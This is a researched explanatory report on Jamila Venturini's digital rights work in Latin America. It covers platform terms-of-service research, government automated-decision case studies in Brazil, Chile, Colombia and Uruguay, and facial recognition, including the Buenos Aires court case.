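# Jamila Venturini on AI, Human Rights and Regulation in Latin America

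## Career, human rights standards and research on platform contracts

Jamila Venturini is a Brazilian journalist and social researcher who co-directs Derechos Digitales with the lawyer J. Carlos Lara. The digital rights organisation has worked across Latin America since 2005. Venturini studies the power that companies and governments gain over people through digital technology. The research first covered the contracts of online platforms, and later automated decisions in public services, facial recognition (software that identifies a person, or verifies an identity, by comparing images of faces) and the laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that Latin American states are drafting. Venturini co-wrote much of this work, and some of it carries only the organisation's name, so not every claim in it can be attributed to Venturini alone.

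Venturini has a journalism degree from the University of São Paulo, according to Internet Policy Review's author page *Jamila Venturini*, and wrote a book on the use in Brazilian classrooms of open educational resources, teaching material that anyone may copy and adapt. Venturini also has a master's degree in social sciences, with a focus on education, from FLACSO Argentina, a graduate school, according to the staff list in Derechos Digitales' *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*. From 2014 to 2017, Venturini worked at the Center for Technology and Society of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) law school in Rio de Janeiro and helped coordinate the study behind *Terms of Service and Human Rights* (2016), by Venturini, Louzada and colleagues. In 2016, Venturini held a Google Policy Fellowship at Access Now, an international digital rights group.

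Venturini had joined Derechos Digitales by 2019, according to the organisation's *reporte anual 2019*, and was regional coordinator by December 2020, according to MyData's conference profile *Jamila Venturini*. On 1 September 2021, Venturini and Lara became co-executive directors. They succeeded María Paz Canales, whose term ran from 2017 to 2021, according to WHO's *Maria Paz Canales*. Derechos Digitales' *The Start of a New Cycle* attributes the shared role to the organisation's growth. Venturini is also a doctoral student at the University of Campinas, according to OECD's *Jamila Rodrigues Venturini*.

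Derechos Digitales publishes research and lobbies for changes in public policy, with staff from more than ten countries. Its early work focused on access, and it helped translate and adapt for Chile the Creative Commons licences, which let authors permit copying in advance. In a joint interview with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), Venturini and Lara recall that people in 2005, the year their organisation and YouTube both started, saw the internet as a way to democratise culture and knowledge. Since then, they say, a handful of powerful companies have come to dominate popular services for making and finding content, and governments have used the same technologies for "questionable purposes". The organisation still defends open access but now gives much more attention to corporate and state power. The interview does not attribute answers to either director individually.

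### The Inter-American system and the three-part test

Venturini writes on behalf of Derechos Digitales that the organisation applies "the principles of legality, necessity, and proportionality" when it examines whether states' uses of AI meet their human rights obligations. Its case studies of government systems use this method. Her statement appears in a collection by Latin American groups that the US-based Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published.

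Many of those obligations come from the Inter-American human rights system, which uses treaties, a commission and a court to hold states in the Americas accountable for how they treat people. Its central treaty is the American Convention on Human Rights. In the same EFF collection, Priscilla Ruiz Guillén, of the free-expression group Artículo 19, identifies the convention's first two articles as the source of a state's duty to respect and guarantee rights. People who can't get a remedy in their own country can petition the commission, which may investigate, make recommendations and sometimes send the case to the court. The court's judgments bind the states that have accepted its jurisdiction, including Brazil and Chile.

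Few rights are absolute, and the three-part test determines which limits on rights are acceptable. Venturini and colleagues apply it to freedom of expression, where a restriction must be based on a clear and accessible law, serve a recognised aim (protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, health or morals), and be both necessary and the least restrictive way to achieve that aim. Venturini's shorter formula lists necessity and proportionality separately and leaves the legitimate aim implicit.

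Suppose a town wants the patients in its hospital to sleep. A published by-law against loudspeakers in the surrounding streets after ten at night would probably pass. If a police officer breaks up a quiet vigil there without a rule that authorizes it, the action fails at the first step. A by-law that forbids every gathering in town has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, but it still fails because the loudspeaker rule would have been enough to let the patients sleep.

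### Fifty contracts and three coders

The test applies to states, but much of what people may say online depends on terms of service, the contracts that platforms write and users must accept. *Terms of service and human rights*, the 2016 book Venturini wrote with Luiza Louzada, Marilia Maciel, Nicolo Zingales, Konstantinos Stylianou and Luca Belli, examines how those contracts treat freedom of expression, privacy and due process, which here means fair procedure and access to a court. The FGV repository's record of the book describes a partnership with the Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation. Many of the criteria used to assess the contracts came from the Council's guide for internet users, and others came from United Nations and Inter-American experts on freedom of expression.

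The project ran from September 2014 to March 2016 and covered 50 free services, including Facebook, Gmail, Twitter, Wikipedia and Riseup, a small email provider. Venturini and colleagues turned the human rights documents into 32 questions, five on expression, eighteen on privacy and nine on due process. Three coders, one at FGV and two at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, read the contracts independently. They answered each question with yes, no, contradictory or, if the contract had no relevant clause, empty.

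The majority answer among the three coders was used, with some exceptions. If one coder found a relevant clause and the other two found nothing, the first coder's answer was used, on the reasoning that any clause an ordinary user might find and take as binding could affect that user's behaviour. A single "contradictory" answer overrode the other two, and a three-way split also counted as contradictory. For each question, a platform scored one point if all three coders agreed, half a point if two agreed and zero if none did. The question's agreement score was the average across the 50 platforms.

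Agreement scores ranged from 63% to 95%, and the half-points inflate them. The lowest score, on whether a platform must announce changes to its terms, could mean that readers agreed unanimously on as few as 13 of the 50 contracts. The percentages below on arbitration and class actions are solid (95% agreement), but those on notice of changes (63%) and unclear grounds for removal (68%) depend a good deal on who read the contracts.

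| Right | What the contract provides | Yes (%) | No (%) | Contradictory (%) | No clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Monitors or removes content on unclear grounds | 46 | 8 | 40 | 6 |
| Expression | Notifies and hears the author before removal on a complaint | 4 | 52 | 8 | 36 |
| Expression | Notifies the user and allows a challenge before closing an account | 0 | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Privacy | Lets third parties track users | 80 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
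| Privacy | Shares data for commercial purposes | 62 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Privacy | Scans private content such as emails | 44 | 6 | 4 | 46 |
| Privacy | Deletes personal data after an account closes | 12 | 10 | 18 | 60 |
| Privacy | Gives data to authorities only after a specific legal process | 10 | 54 | 30 | 6 |
| Due process | Must notify users before changing the terms | 30 | 12 | 56 | 2 |
| Due process | Imposes arbitration | 34 | 0 | 2 | 64 |
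| Due process | Makes users waive class actions | 26 | 0 | 4 | 70 |
| Due process | Imposes a specific jurisdiction for disputes | 86 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

On freedom of expression, the contracts favoured people who complain about content over those who post it. Seventy per cent included instructions for reporting someone else's content, but only two of the 50 platforms promised to hear from the person who posted it before acting on a complaint. Venturini and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits explains the gap. US copyright law shields a host from liability if it removes material promptly after a complaint, and gives it little reason to hear from the person who posted it.

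The privacy results are more mixed. About 74% of the contracts let users edit and delete their personal data, though most did not specify whether this included records that the platform had collected automatically. But 66% allowed the platform to track users on other websites. Five platforms promised to release data to the authorities only after a specific legal process. According to the book, this suggests that the market could sustain such promises, though five platforms are limited evidence for that conclusion.

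The study measured only what platforms promised in their contracts. A platform might warn users before closing their accounts without having committed to do so, and the coders left out help pages that were not part of the contract. A missing clause also means different things in different rows. Users can still go to court if a contract has no arbitration clause, but they have nothing to rely on if it has no clause on deletion. The 50 contracts are also not all independent. Gmail, Google Drive, Google Groups and Google Plus shared one set of general terms and one privacy policy, yet each was given the same weight as Facebook or Riseup.

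Most of the documents dated from 2012 to early 2015, and the law has changed since. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right to get a copy of their data and, in many cases, to have it erased. Brazil's own data protection law followed in 2020. Since 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms to give reasons when they remove content or suspend accounts, and all but the smallest must run a complaints procedure. These laws address the worst results in the table. A recount today would probably show better results for users in Europe, and perhaps in Brazil, but it is harder to guess how much results would improve elsewhere in Latin America.

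### Private ordering

Belli and Venturini (2016), who both helped write the book, built a larger argument on its results in *Private ordering and the rise of terms of service as cyber-regulation*. They treat terms of service as a form of government. In private ordering, private parties make and enforce rules instead of the state, and they argue that this now shapes much of life online.

The argument starts from the premise that almost everything people do online passes through private companies, both platforms and internet providers. Each company writes its own terms and can change them at its discretion. The contract study supports this well.

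Users are in a weak position because terms of service are standard contracts, which they can accept or refuse but not negotiate. The usual defence of freedom of contract is that informed adults only make bargains that benefit them. Belli and Venturini, following the legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren, reply that this defence holds only where the market works, and that a market does not work when one side knows far more than the other.

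The third premise is that a company can enforce its rules by building them into its service, without the police and courts a state needs to apply its laws. For example, an algorithm can block an upload, and an access provider can slow an application. Belli and Venturini have good evidence of this for access providers. A 2012 investigation by European telecoms regulators found that contracts across the EU frequently provided for blocking or slowing peer-to-peer file sharing. The evidence for platforms is weaker because the coders read contracts and did not observe software, although few people would now dispute that platforms filter automatically.

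On these premises, one company can make a rule, enforce it and, through compulsory arbitration, shape how disputes over it end. Modern constitutions deliberately separate those powers. Belli and Venturini conclude that such a contract can be as binding as law, or more so. A person can break a statute and then argue the case before a judge, whereas a blocked post never appears, and the rule behind it applies in every country where the service runs.

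The article's claim that contracts bind more tightly than law needs qualifying. The article itself acknowledges that access providers have less discretion under net neutrality rules, which limit discrimination between kinds of internet traffic. Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, also voids any clause that sends disputes abroad without offering Brazilian users a Brazilian court. In the study, 86% of the contracts fixed a jurisdiction, but the coders set national law aside and counted such clauses whether or not a Brazilian judge would uphold them. Even a void clause stands in practice until somebody sues, and the book warns that a lawsuit may cost a user too much. It is therefore easier to defend the narrower claim that the contract binds more tightly where the law is silent or expensive to invoke.

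Venturini and colleagues dispute the argument that most users need not read platform terms because companies draft them with an informed minority of readers in mind. This argument is a more careful version of the defence that users accept the terms voluntarily and can leave if they dislike them. In response, Venturini and colleagues cite research on online software purchases, in which fewer than 1% of shoppers read the licence. They also cite an estimate that a person would need 76 eight-hour days to read the privacy policies of the websites visited in one year. Language is a further barrier, because in February 2016 only 21 of the 50 platforms offered all their policies in Portuguese.

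The stronger part of the objection is that users could leave. Some services offered a real choice. A user who wanted an email service that did not mine messages for advertising could choose Riseup, and 28% of the platforms allowed anonymity or pseudonyms. Leaving a social network is harder because the user's contacts stay behind. Switching platforms also would not have helped with account closure, since none of the 50 contracts promised both notice and a chance to object. The consent argument does not apply to people who never signed a contract, and the book cites research showing that Facebook's buttons on other websites tracked non-users too.

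Another objection is that human rights treaties bind states, whereas a private forum about knitting may ban political posts without a law authorizing it. Legal systems differ on how far rights apply between private parties. Brazilian courts apply constitutional rights to private dealings, while US courts generally enforce them only against public authorities. For companies, the book relies mainly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They give companies a responsibility to respect rights but lack the force of a treaty. The book goes too far when it assigns platforms an "obligation to comply with due process", because it bases this on a report by a UN secretary-general, which is not binding. It also reprints more careful recommendations from a UN internet forum group. Under these, a platform may remove whatever its terms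 clearly forbid, and is held to the limits of the law only where its service has become essential to the exercise of fundamental rights in a country.

Belli and Venturini accept most of the objection. They write that companies have a responsibility to respect rights, while states have the duty to protect them, which includes overseeing private firms. They ask companies to assess how their terms and algorithms affect users, state restrictions plainly and give notice of changes. They also want national regulators to be able to review the terms, and the technical means behind them, at any time. This leaves the state with final responsibility for protecting rights, which is awkward because the article also warns of "governance by proxy", a term from Elkin-Koren and Eldar Haber for governments working through private intermediaries to get around constitutional limits on their own power. A regulator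 with access to every platform's rules and algorithms would therefore need close oversight too.

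## Automated decisions in Latin American governments: four case studies

Governments, like platforms, can build rules into software, but people cannot opt out of dealing with the state by closing an account. *Automated decision-making in public administration in Latin America* (Velasco Fuentes and Venturini, 2021) compares four government systems, one each from Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. Derechos Digitales published the comparison with Canadian research funding. It is based on case studies written by researchers living in the four countries. Venturini helped coordinate the case studies but did not write them.

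The case studies use the term "automated decision-making" rather than "AI". It covers any computer system that makes, ranks or supports decisions about people, including one that only sorts files for an official. The argument for this term comes from AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, which considers "AI" too vague for analysing particular systems and thinks "intelligence" wrongly suggests human intentions. A simple scoring formula can also do serious harm without counting as AI.

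Velasco Fuentes and Venturini say that their four cases are not strictly AI, which seems wrong for at least one of them. The Chilean system learned from past records to predict what would happen to children. That fits the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which all four countries have signed and which covers machine-based systems that make predictions for human purposes. The practical argument for the broader term is stronger, because an agency could escape a law limited to "AI" by calling its system a formula. But "decision-making" suggests that the software decides, and Velasco Fuentes and Venturini acknowledge that these systems did not necessarily do so on their own.

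Each of the four cases was chosen because technology was central to a public policy, and together they cover employment, child welfare, justice and health. Local researchers worked in the second half of 2020 from a common template covering the national context, the law, the data, the decision to adopt the system and its technical design. Because of the pandemic, they relied mostly on documents and formal requests for information, with some remote interviews.

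### Brazil: matching workers to jobs

Brazil's National Employment System (SINE) holds records on about 65 million workers and connects job seekers with employers. Bruno, Cardoso and Faltay (2021) report in *The National Employment System and automated management of unemployment* that SINE accounted for only 3.53% of the workers who filled formal vacancies in 2018. They interviewed 11 people for the Brazilian case study.

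Under a November 2020 agreement, Microsoft was to supply tools for matching and profiling workers. Matching compares a worker's education, goals and preferred locations with the vacancies on SINE's website. Profiling sorts workers by their chances of finding another job, which influences the vacancies the site recommends and the training the government offers. Bruno and colleagues see a risk that the tools will work against people who fail to find jobs, even though a public employment service exists to help them.

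Microsoft won the agreement by answering a public call for proposals on the economic effects of the pandemic, but it had been testing its tools on SINE data since 2019. The government contributed no money. Microsoft's *Relatório de Impacto Social no Brasil* describes a donation of cloud credits to help connect people and their skills with jobs.

Velasco Fuentes and Venturini suspect that Microsoft stood to gain valuable data in return. Some official documents mention feeding information on vacancies and sought-after skills into the Economic Graph, a statistical tool run by LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The authors call this a transfer of "government intelligence" to a private company and from the South to the Global North. Their evidence shows that Microsoft had an opportunity to get the data but not that it did, since the signed agreement does not specifically mention the LinkedIn tool.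 Brazilian law generally bars the state from passing personal data to companies, but the authors think a cooperation agreement may be enough to qualify for an exception. SINE also did not need workers' consent to reuse their data for public policy. Figures on skills and vacancies could be useful to Microsoft without identifying anyone, so stricter privacy rules might not prevent the transfer that worries the authors most.

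The only public participation they found was a survey that officials invited 80 workers, employers and SINE staff to answer. A council of government, union and business representatives already oversaw employment funds, but nobody consulted it on the agreement. People inside the responsible agency said that profiling had not produced good results in testing, but the project went ahead.

Brazil's data protection law lets a worker who objects to an automated decision ask for a review. The law was meant to guarantee a human reviewer, but a presidential veto removed that requirement, so another program may do the review. Workers still have the right to ask about the criteria behind a decision.

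### Chile: ranking children by risk

Chile's Child Alert System gives children risk scores that municipal children's offices use to decide which families to approach. It is meant to prevent violations of children's rights, but no database records all such violations. The developers therefore trained the model on a substitute, contact with Sename, the state service that then handled child protection and young offenders. Valderrama (2021) explains in *The Child Alert System* that the model performed best at predicting whether a child would be separated from the family within two years.

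The developers used records on about 3.9 million children under 16, with names removed. The data included 280 variables for each child, drawn from sources such as school records, earlier contact with Sename, health risks in pregnancy and crime near the home. They trained the model on two thirds of the records and tested it on the rest. They chose LASSO regression, a statistical method that simplifies the formula by reducing the weight of uninformative variables to zero.

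They then checked what share of the children who were later separated from their families had scores in the top 5%. The best result was 77.5%, for children aged 14 and 15, and the worst was 40.1%, for those under four. For children who died, no version put more than 35.6% in the top 5%. The top 5% of 3.9 million is about 196,000 children. The developers did not publish a false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of those children the model would have flagged wrongly. Valderrama expects the number to be large.

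Sebastián Piñera promised a child alert system in the programme for his 2018–2022 presidency. In May 2018 Rhema Vaithianathan, a researcher at Auckland University of Technology who had built similar models in New Zealand and the United States, met ministry staff in Chile. The ministry opened a tender that September with a budget of 159 million pesos, about US$231,000. The only bidder was a joint venture between Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile and the Auckland university's commercial arm. Experience counted for 60% of the marks. Ethics was not scored, although the winner had to identify ethical problems later.

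Valderrama thinks the tender was tailored to this bidder, and notes that Vaithianathan spoke at a seminar with ministry officials a week after the tender opened. That looks bad, but few teams anywhere had built such models, which might also explain the lack of competition. The Auckland centre's page, *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, describes a three-month contract to explore feasibility. Officials told Valderrama that the ministry had not significantly changed the model since then for its pilot offices.

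The pilot covered 12 municipalities. A coordinator received a ranked list of children, and case managers tried to contact their families, who could refuse to take part. Officials came to describe the score as one of several inputs, though it was the largest. In November 2020 it accounted for 56.8% of the children receiving support, compared with 32% for an early childhood programme and 11.2% for alerts from local professionals.

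Public records contain more about poor families because those families use more public services. The developers acknowledged that the model was therefore better at finding children at risk in poor homes than in rich ones. They thought this mattered less than it would in a tool that informs parole decisions, because a high score led only to an offer of help. Valderrama replies that more visits to poor neighbourhoods will produce more alerts there, which may lead to still more visits. *Technology & Human Rights*, from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, adds that the system will probably flag indigenous children disproportionately, because indigenous groups have Chile's highest poverty rates. Neither source measured these effects in the pilot.

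### The Chilean system under the three-part test

The comparison and the Chilean study provide enough evidence to apply the three-part test to the system step by step, though neither does so. The main right at stake is privacy.

Most of the argument about legality comes from the studies. Valderrama found that the bill to create the children's offices was still in Congress, so neither the offices nor the alert system had its own legal framework. The ministry relied on its general power to define "targeting instruments" for social programmes. It also asked parents for consent. Velasco Fuentes and Venturini accept that this met the requirements of Chile's privacy law, but they object that the consent form covered data for "targeting" services and did not mention a predictive ranking.

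The conclusion that the system failed the legality step goes beyond what they wrote, but it follows fairly easily. A parent who knew the state had the power to target benefits could not have foreseen that it would predict family separations. Consent also came too late, because case managers asked for it when they contacted the family, after the system had ranked the child.

Protecting children is a legitimate aim, but the studies don't rule on whether the ranking was necessary. The other two sources of alerts found 43.2% of the children without using a predictive score, which suggests a less intrusive alternative. The ministry could answer that those sources miss children whom no professional has noticed. Deciding between these positions would require knowing whether the score found children who needed help and whether the help worked. Valderrama asked how many children's scores had risen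 or fallen over six months, and the ministry replied that it did not have the percentages. The state has to justify a restriction, and it had not shown that this one was necessary, though a better evaluation might have done so.

Valderrama calls for a review of proportionality but does not carry one out. Families could refuse help without a penalty, which counts in the system's favour. But the ministry combined sensitive records from many agencies, and an unrequested visit could stigmatise a family or start a conflict within it. Valderrama found no procedure for repairing such harm. Scoring children on this scale is difficult to justify without evidence that the visits do some good, even if an unwanted offer of help is a small burden for one family.

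### Colombia and Uruguay: a court's files and a pandemic app

In Colombia, people can ask a judge to protect their fundamental rights through a complaint called a tutela, and the Constitutional Court selects some of these cases for review. Requests rose from 370,000 in 2009 to 620,000 in 2019. PretorIA, a text-analysis system, labels the rulings with predefined categories and produces summary sheets and statistics. It grew out of Prometea, an Argentine system from the University of Buenos Aires that could also make predictions. The court had no money for the project, so private donors paid for it through an alliance based at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá.

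Early announcements suggested that PretorIA would make predictions too, but the court's version did not. Velasco Fuentes and Venturini could not infer any effect on individual rights from the available information. They thought the system might make the court more open, because the court's criteria for choosing cases had not always been public. They recommend watching for bias, since a missing label could still cause staff to overlook a deserving case. They object mostly to the name, which ends in the Spanish abbreviation for AI and, they think, overstates what the software does.

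Uruguay's Coronavirus UY app let people report symptoms, consult health workers remotely and, from June 2020, learn whether they had been near an infected person. The software company GeneXus presented the first version two days after the country's first COVID-19 cases. GeneXus and other companies worked on the app for free, without a public tender. The app is a weaker example of automated decision-making than the other systems because it mainly gave users information and services.

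About 17% of Uruguay's population used the app in December 2020. Some studies estimate that 40% to 60% of people must use such an app for it to have a substantial effect, although lower use could help alongside other measures. Contact tracing also required a fairly recent phone, which raised concerns that richer people would be over-represented in the data. Uruguay had the best safeguards of the four countries, including an established data protection authority, and anyone could request the app's source code. But emergency rules allowed the processing of pandemic health data without prior consent.

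### Common findings and the efficiency argument

Velasco Fuentes and Venturini conclude that outside organisations usually proposed the technology and governments then adopted it without first establishing that they needed it. This describes Brazil and Uruguay well. Chile is a weaker example because the alert system was already in a presidential programme and the ministry paid for it from public funds.

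The four governments did little to involve the public. In Chile, the developers held only five interviews with national experts. One was with Velasco and a colleague from Derechos Digitales, so a co-author of the comparison had a small part in the consultation it criticises. Chile planned outside evaluations and a bias audit, but no results had appeared by March 2021. The authors knew of no audits of the Colombian and Uruguayan systems, and Brazil's work plan included no audit specific to the new tools.

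Active transparency, meaning what public bodies publish unprompted, was poor in most of the cases, so the researchers had to rely on passive transparency, the answers to formal requests. Chilean officials refused interviews with Valderrama and withheld the age, sex and income profile of the children flagged, saying that it might identify them. They also argued that the system was only a pilot, though it had been running since March 2019. Valderrama argues that a pilot is exactly when outsiders should be able to examine a system. This seems right, since objections are easier to act on before a national rollout.

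The recommendations cover both the management of these systems and the region's democratic shortcomings. They include up-to-date laws, data protection authorities that are independent of the government, and an assessment of each system's effects on rights before it starts. Citizens should take part in the design, and evaluations should continue after launch. Brazil has since given its data protection authority formal autonomy, in 2022, and in 2024 Chile passed a law to create one. The advice on participation is vaguer, and doesn't specify who should take part or whether their objections could stop a project.

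Governments had serious reasons to want these systems. The Colombian court faced a growing caseload, and Brazilian officials hoped profiling would free staff to give workers more individual help. The developers of Chile's system called it an economic and ethical imperative to give scarce preventive services to the families at highest risk. Officials with limited time must choose whom to help first with or without such systems, and their own judgement can also be biased.

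In *Final considerations and recommendations in the comparative report*, the last chapter, which also appeared separately, Venturini and Velasco (2021) reply that governments must demonstrate efficiency in practice, and that even proven efficiency "can never serve as a justification for the violation of rights". The demand for proof is hard to fault, given that Brazil continued profiling after poor test results. The second point is less conclusive, because under the three-part test a system's effectiveness helps determine whether a restriction is a violation at all. A government with good evidence could still win the argument.

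The studies also describe possible harms much more often than actual ones. Three of the systems were still being tested or in early use, and four selected cases can't show how common such problems are in the region. Stronger evidence of actual harm comes from Brazil's Emergency Aid, a pandemic cash payment that was not one of the four cases. In the EFF collection, Clarice Tavares of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab reports that people missed out on the aid because of inconsistencies in their registration data, with no human making the decision and no procedure for challenging it.

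### What happened after 2021

The Chilean system has the clearest later history. Congress passed the law on children's rights guarantees in 2022, according to Centro de Políticas Públicas UC's *Propuestas presidenciales en cuidado alternativo* (2025). The budget office, Dipres, has said the children's offices in 14 municipalities use a predictive score from the same part of the ministry. The offices then spread from 90 of Chile's 345 municipalities in 2022 to 199 in 2023, with 320 expected for 2025, according to Dipres' *Indicadores de desempeño año 2025*. Those figures don't show how many offices use the score.

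A text in Chile's official gazette, Diario Oficial (2026), cites a decree on a "targeting" instrument for detecting risks to children's rights. The legal basis is therefore stronger than in 2021, but the government has kept the label that Valderrama considered misleading. The 2018 tender did not require checks for statistical fairness or an analysis of risks. In December 2022 the state purchasing agency issued standard terms for AI projects that required both, according to World Privacy Forum (2024). Those terms were compulsory for only about a year.

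Less is clear about the other three cases. Bruno, Faltay and Pereira returned to the Brazilian case in *Automatização e Desemprego* (2023), but they did their research from August to December 2020, too early to show whether the tools helped people find work. In March 2021, Colombia's court expected to be using PretorIA fully that year. Uruguay's app was then in its fourth version, and the health emergency that was the basis for its exceptions to consent ended in 2022.

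Derechos Digitales continued the series. In the EFF collection, Venturini counts six completed case studies and four more about to appear. Venturini reports on the organisation's behalf that "multiple shortcomings persist", and one is that public bodies still fail to meet their duties on access to information. In November 2024 Derechos Digitales published *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a collective study of experiences and risks to human rights.

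In September 2025, Chile's Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information, sent its own requests to 18 public bodies that might use automated systems in decisions on benefits or services. Ten said they had such systems, five gave incomplete answers and one replied after the legal deadline, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). Passive transparency thus worked better than it had for Valderrama, but active transparency was still weak, as six of the ten bodies with automated systems lacked the web section the Council recommends for describing them.

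The Council's president, Natalia González, welcomed the technology but said that the constitutional duty to publish official procedures also applies when those procedures use algorithms. Radio Nuevo Mundo named systems that cover pensions, medical leave, school admissions and the allocation of polling places. It mentioned the office behind the Child Alert score only in connection with that office's register of households.

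## Facial recognition and the AI bills in Brazil and Chile

Regulators disagree about which uses of AI a law should ban and which it should allow with safeguards. Facial recognition in public places is the hard case. A camera used to find one wanted person has to scan everyone who walks past, so even a perfectly accurate system intrudes on people who aren't suspected of anything. Some groups think this alone justifies a ban, while others would allow the cameras under a clear law with independent checks.

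A facial recognition system needs cameras, software and a database of known faces. The software turns each face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with the stored ones. *Se presenta como amigos del tribunal*, a 2021 court brief by Derechos Digitales, explains that the result is a probability, never a certain match. Small error rates matter because crowds are large. Suppose 200,000 people pass the cameras in a day, 20 of them wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It will produce about 200 false alerts and at most 20 correct ones.

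### Venturini's case against the cameras

Venturini's main text on facial recognition is *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, a regional survey written with Vladimir Garay of Derechos Digitales for Al Sur, a coalition of eleven Latin American digital rights groups. It counts 38 government systems in nine countries, including ten in Chile. Of these systems, 22 were in operation and 31 were for watching public spaces. Researchers from the member groups gathered the data in April and May 2021 through information requests, interviews and searches. The list is incomplete and leaves out private uses, such as those in shops and banks.

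The first argument concerns legality. Governments claimed a legal basis for only 14 of the 38 systems, and most of the laws they cited covered other matters, such as ordinary video cameras or fare evasion on public transport. Those systems would have difficulty passing the first step of the three-part test. But a legislature can fix that by passing a law, so this is more an objection to how governments introduced the cameras than to the cameras themselves.

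Venturini and Garay also argue that the software makes more mistakes with women, trans people and people with dark skin. They cite a Brazilian count in which 90% of 151 people arrested through facial recognition were Black, compared with a little over half of Brazil's population. The count doesn't show that the software caused the gap, because it covers arrests, not errors, and Brazilian police already arrest Black people disproportionately. Perfectly accurate software could produce the same result if police put the cameras in Black neighbourhoods or worked from a skewed list of suspects.

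The third argument is that people who expect the police to identify them at a protest may stay at home, even if nobody misuses the footage. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) offers some evidence from Argentina, based on interviews with 21 people, including journalists, activists and pensioners. Some had become more selective about joining demonstrations because they feared repression or later identification. The interviews can't show how common this is, or separate the effects of facial recognition from those of the drones, social media monitoring and police force they also faced.

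Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. In Chile the researchers could identify the suppliers of only one of the ten systems. Paraguay's government declared information about its cameras a matter of national security, and the digital rights group TEDIC challenged the declaration in court. In Mexico the Chinese company Dahua said it had adapted its algorithms to the "Mexican phenotype", which suggests to Venturini and Garay that the company had access to Mexican faces for training.

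Venturini also discussed facial recognition in *Necesitamos más transparencia y debate sobre el uso de las tecnologías* (2021), an interview with the journal *Sur* alongside Michel Roberto de Souza, then the organisation's public policy director. She said that cameras in a metro monitor people who depend on public transport but not those who have other ways to travel. She also said it was unclear whether the promise Amazon, IBM and Microsoft made in 2020 to stop selling facial recognition to police applied outside the United States.

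The survey's subtitle calls facial recognition a "perverse technology", but its conclusion demands strict democratic controls and does not explicitly call for a ban. In the *Sur* interview, Venturini described facial recognition as mass surveillance and said there were many doubts about whether it could meet human rights standards. She also said that the systems were spreading without specific rules, so rules were needed to reduce the risks, and that some investigations might need particular technologies, within narrow limits. The 2021 court brief, which J. Carlos Lara and Paula Jaramillo filed for the organisation, goes further and supports a ban wherever a government can't meet the conditions. The brief alone doesn't show that Venturini holds that position.

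### The Buenos Aires fugitive system

Governments defend the cameras as a way to catch criminals, and many voters seem to agree. Chatham House, a British policy institute, calls the public safety argument "compelling" in a region where crime is rising. The city of Buenos Aires has made this argument in the most detail, because it had to defend its system in court.

The city launched its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in April 2019. The system compared the faces of people passing the city's cameras with those of people on CONARC, Argentina's national list of those wanted by the courts. The Argentine company Danaide received the contract, worth about US$1.5 million, without a tender. The software apparently came from the Russian company NtechLab.

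The appeal ruling, Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2023), sets out the city's defence. The system had led police to 2,048 people, some wanted for murder or sexual abuse and others for fraud or property crimes. After an alert, officers checked the person's identity and consulted the court that had issued the warrant before making an arrest. The city blamed false positives on mistakes in the national list, and said there had been none since it adjusted the system in September 2019.

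This is a serious defence, though politicians exaggerated it. In El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*, Emmanuel Ferrario, the city's deputy head of government, claims that facial recognition caught more than 2,000 "murderers and rapists". The city's own filing contradicts this claim. The total also doesn't show how many of these people the police would have found anyway.

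An official note cited in the case recorded 141 false positives against 1,648 people handed over to the courts, or about one for every twelve. Guillermo Ibarrola spent six days in detention, and officers were already moving him to a provincial prison when the mistake was discovered, according to Derechos Digitales. Somebody had entered his identity number in the records in place of a namesake's. The national list was generally in poor condition. In May 2019 a UN expert found 61 minors among its 46,479 names, and two of the people wanted for assault and robbery were supposedly aged two and three. The city later helped to reduce the list to about 19,000 names.

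So the city was partly right that the list was to blame. But Roberto Gallardo, one of the judges who heard the case, replied that the court had to assess the whole system, including the data it relied on. His view is better, because even accurate software will identify the wrong person if the list contains an error about who is wanted.

The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital law group, had brought the case in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS joined it as a plaintiff. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) reports that police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people in the national identity register, and had used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the wanted list. The 15,000 figure is more damaging because the law allowed searches only for people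 on the list or named in a court order. The 7.5 million may include people the cameras never looked for, because the register agreement also covered other police work.

Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022. In July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's challenge to the suspension, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). A new judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled in September that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, and the appeal court upheld that decision in April 2023.

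The ruling went against the system, as CELS says, but on narrower grounds than the plaintiffs wanted. The city had run the cameras without the oversight bodies that its own law required, and the appeal court thought it "premature" to strike down the technology before those safeguards had been tried. It ruled that the system could restart only once the oversight bodies were working, tests had established whether the software affects some groups more than others, and the city had informed residents through neighbourhood security forums and heard their comments.

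The court therefore ruled mainly on legality. It left open whether scanning a whole city to find 19,000 people is necessary and proportionate, the question that divides supporters of safeguards from supporters of a ban. CELS argued that police had many less intrusive ways to find fugitives. The public prosecutor thought the system was proportionate to the aim of reducing crime. Neither could cite a comparison with ordinary police work, which a court would need in order to decide.

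The testing condition may be the hardest to meet. The city had bought a licence for the software but had no access to its source code. Tomás Pomar of ODIA writes in the EFF collection that the manufacturer refused to show its datasets even after the plaintiffs won. Testers could still measure error rates without the datasets by running photographs of known people through the system, but they would need the city's cooperation.

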